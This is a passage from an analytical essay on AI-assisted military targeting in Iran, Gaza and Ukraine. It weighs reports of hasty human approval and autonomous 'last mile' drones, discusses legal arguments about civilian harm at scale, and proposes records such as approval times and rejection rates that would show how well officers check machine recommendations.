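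Officials have not been fully candid in public. Cooper told Congress in May that the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had still not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit.

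In September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) attributed the quoted phrase to the American investigation. Press TV is Iran's state broadcaster and relied on unnamed officials, so its account deserves little weight by itself. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published any findings by early December 2026.

### What Congress has learned

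On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). This was apparently the hearing described in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group of House members that examines human rights issues and can't pass laws. The hearing's five witnesses came from rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon. The material the commission added to the record included Abraham's Lavender report and other journalism, so the hearing was a better source of arguments than of new facts about American targeting.

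More powerful members of Congress don't seem much better informed, judging by NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, told the site he was confident there is a human in the loop during strikes. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) has since listed questions for legislators to ask defence officials about AI targeting and civilian protection.

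### When a drone loses its pilot

The problem is different in Ukraine because the software is often inside the weapon. Both sides jam radio links, and drone pilots have become prime targets, so designers have let the drone complete the attack alone. In the common arrangement, a remote pilot selects the target and AI steers the drone over the "last mile" (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

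In that arrangement the pilot confirms the target before the link is lost, and nobody confirms it again. The remaining flight can be short, since a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. A civilian could still walk into view then, and the pilot couldn't call off the attack, just as an artillery crew can't call back a shell it has fired. The pilot's decision comes fairly close to the moment of impact, and the pilot has usually seen the target, unlike many officers in a targeting headquarters.

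Most Ukrainian drones have less autonomy than this. *Ukranian Drones*, apparently a repost of an earlier New York Times feature, reports that drones under full human control are far more common and cause most battlefield wounds. At the time, no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of an attack.

That may have changed on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told Kramer that operators had directed the drone towards the station and that it then chose its exact target, most likely the propane tanks. The physical evidence is unusually good. The drones investigators recovered in the city had no antennas and contained small Nvidia computers with unencrypted code and images. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs, but the interpretation of the code comes from one side in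 the war.

The drone hit a wall on the way and exploded, so it doesn't seem to have selected the three people it killed. Russian operators had chosen the petrol station, and somebody had trained the software to recognise propane tanks. As in Gaza, people made important decisions about whom the attack would endanger before the machine's part in it began.

Ukraine has also tested full autonomy. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently its defence minister, acknowledged a test in an interview with Kramer. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a Ukrainian manufacturer's account of what may be an earlier one. The manufacturer said that two years before, it had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met, and they reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. The manufacturer has a product to sell, and the test was a one-off. If the account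 is accurate, the last human judgment was that nobody in the area needed protecting.

### Lawful strikes in larger numbers

All of these cases raise the question of whether people approve the wrong targets. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, are worried about attacks on lawful targets. The law of war never obliges a commander to attack a lawful target, and armed forces have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find every target. Software that finds targets much faster removes that last limit, so armed forces can come closer to carrying out every attack the law allows.

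The law sets no obvious limit on total civilian deaths, because it weighs civilian harm one attack at a time. Suppose a commander approves 50 strikes, each likely to kill two civilians and each against a target important enough to make the strike lawful. About 100 civilians die. If software finds enough targets for 1,000 such strikes, about 2,000 die, and no lawyer has to assess whether that total is too high.

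The Gospel's history gives the argument some support. According to the Post, the Israeli military turned to the system when it was running low on targets and wanted to keep up the pace of bombing. Without the system, the shortage might have given commanders a reason to pause and ask what further bombing would achieve.

The main objection is that finding targets faster could end a war sooner and save lives, as Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America argued to the Post. This argument is strongest when the extra targets are militarily important, such as missile launchers. It is weaker for the low-ranking militants whom one Israeli officer called "garbage targets". The army reportedly didn't want to use expensive guided bombs on them.

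Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical. Nobody knows whether an army without such software would have destroyed less of Gaza or bombed with less information. He and Shany discuss, as one remedy, presuming that a strike is unlawful if software helped to produce the target and civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Another is to allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Someone would have to define "high-value", and an enemy might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians.

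The argument implies that officers' careful approval of each target isn't enough to limit the overall destruction. A staff could spend half an hour reviewing every target, reject every mistaken one and still take part in far more destruction than any of its members would have chosen. Whoever decides how many targets to seek has to set that limit.

### Why the experiments and the leaks disagree

The leaks from Gaza seem to conflict with the Israeli experiment in *Black Box Warfare*, in which military personnel gave less weight to information from a machine than to information from a human analyst. However, the conditions were very different.

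Participants in the experiment knew whether a person or a machine had supplied the information. Some Israeli commanders reportedly didn't, and officers can't be averse to an algorithm they don't know was used. The participants also had no superior demanding more targets and no casualty limit that had already decided how many deaths were acceptable. Someone who thinks carefully about a few hypothetical strikes may behave differently when considering the fortieth real strike of a shift.

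The leaks and the survey are biased in opposite directions. People who talk to journalists about secret work are often troubled by it, so six intelligence officers can't represent everyone who approved targets. Survey respondents know that researchers will examine their answers and may take more care than usual. The leaks are more reliable about rules than about habits. A critic may exaggerate how careless colleagues were, but the military could use a document to disprove a false claim that the two-source requirement had fallen to one.

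The leaks also don't show how long the same officers spent on targets that human analysts had found. If the officers also spent 20 seconds on those, their haste had little to do with trust in machines.

### Records that would settle it

Armed forces could answer much of this from their own records. Approval times would be most useful alongside the number of targets awaiting approval. If officers take longer when few targets are waiting, time pressure probably explains their haste at other times. If they still take 20 seconds, the cause is more likely to be habit, trust in the software or an instruction not to look further.

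Rejection rates would show the maximum number of errors that officers could have caught. If a program is wrong about 10 per cent of its targets and a unit rejects 0.5 per cent of all targets, the unit catches only one error in 20 even if every rejection is correct. Comparing rejection rates for human and machine recommendations of similar accuracy would test the Israeli experiment's result in real conditions. Comparing rejection rates before and after the two-source rule changed would help to separate the effect of an order from that of individual bias.

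Both comparisons require knowing which recommendations were wrong. Independent analysts would have to audit a random sample of them, including targets that officers rejected and strikes that nobody complained about. RUSI found no sign that Israel was learning from its strikes in this way, and +972 reported that the army had stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants.

A digital system such as Maven could presumably log who opened which evidence and for how long, but the Pentagon may not have kept even simpler records. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it couldn't determine whether anyone had used AI. An audit would first need each target's file to show where the recommendation came from.
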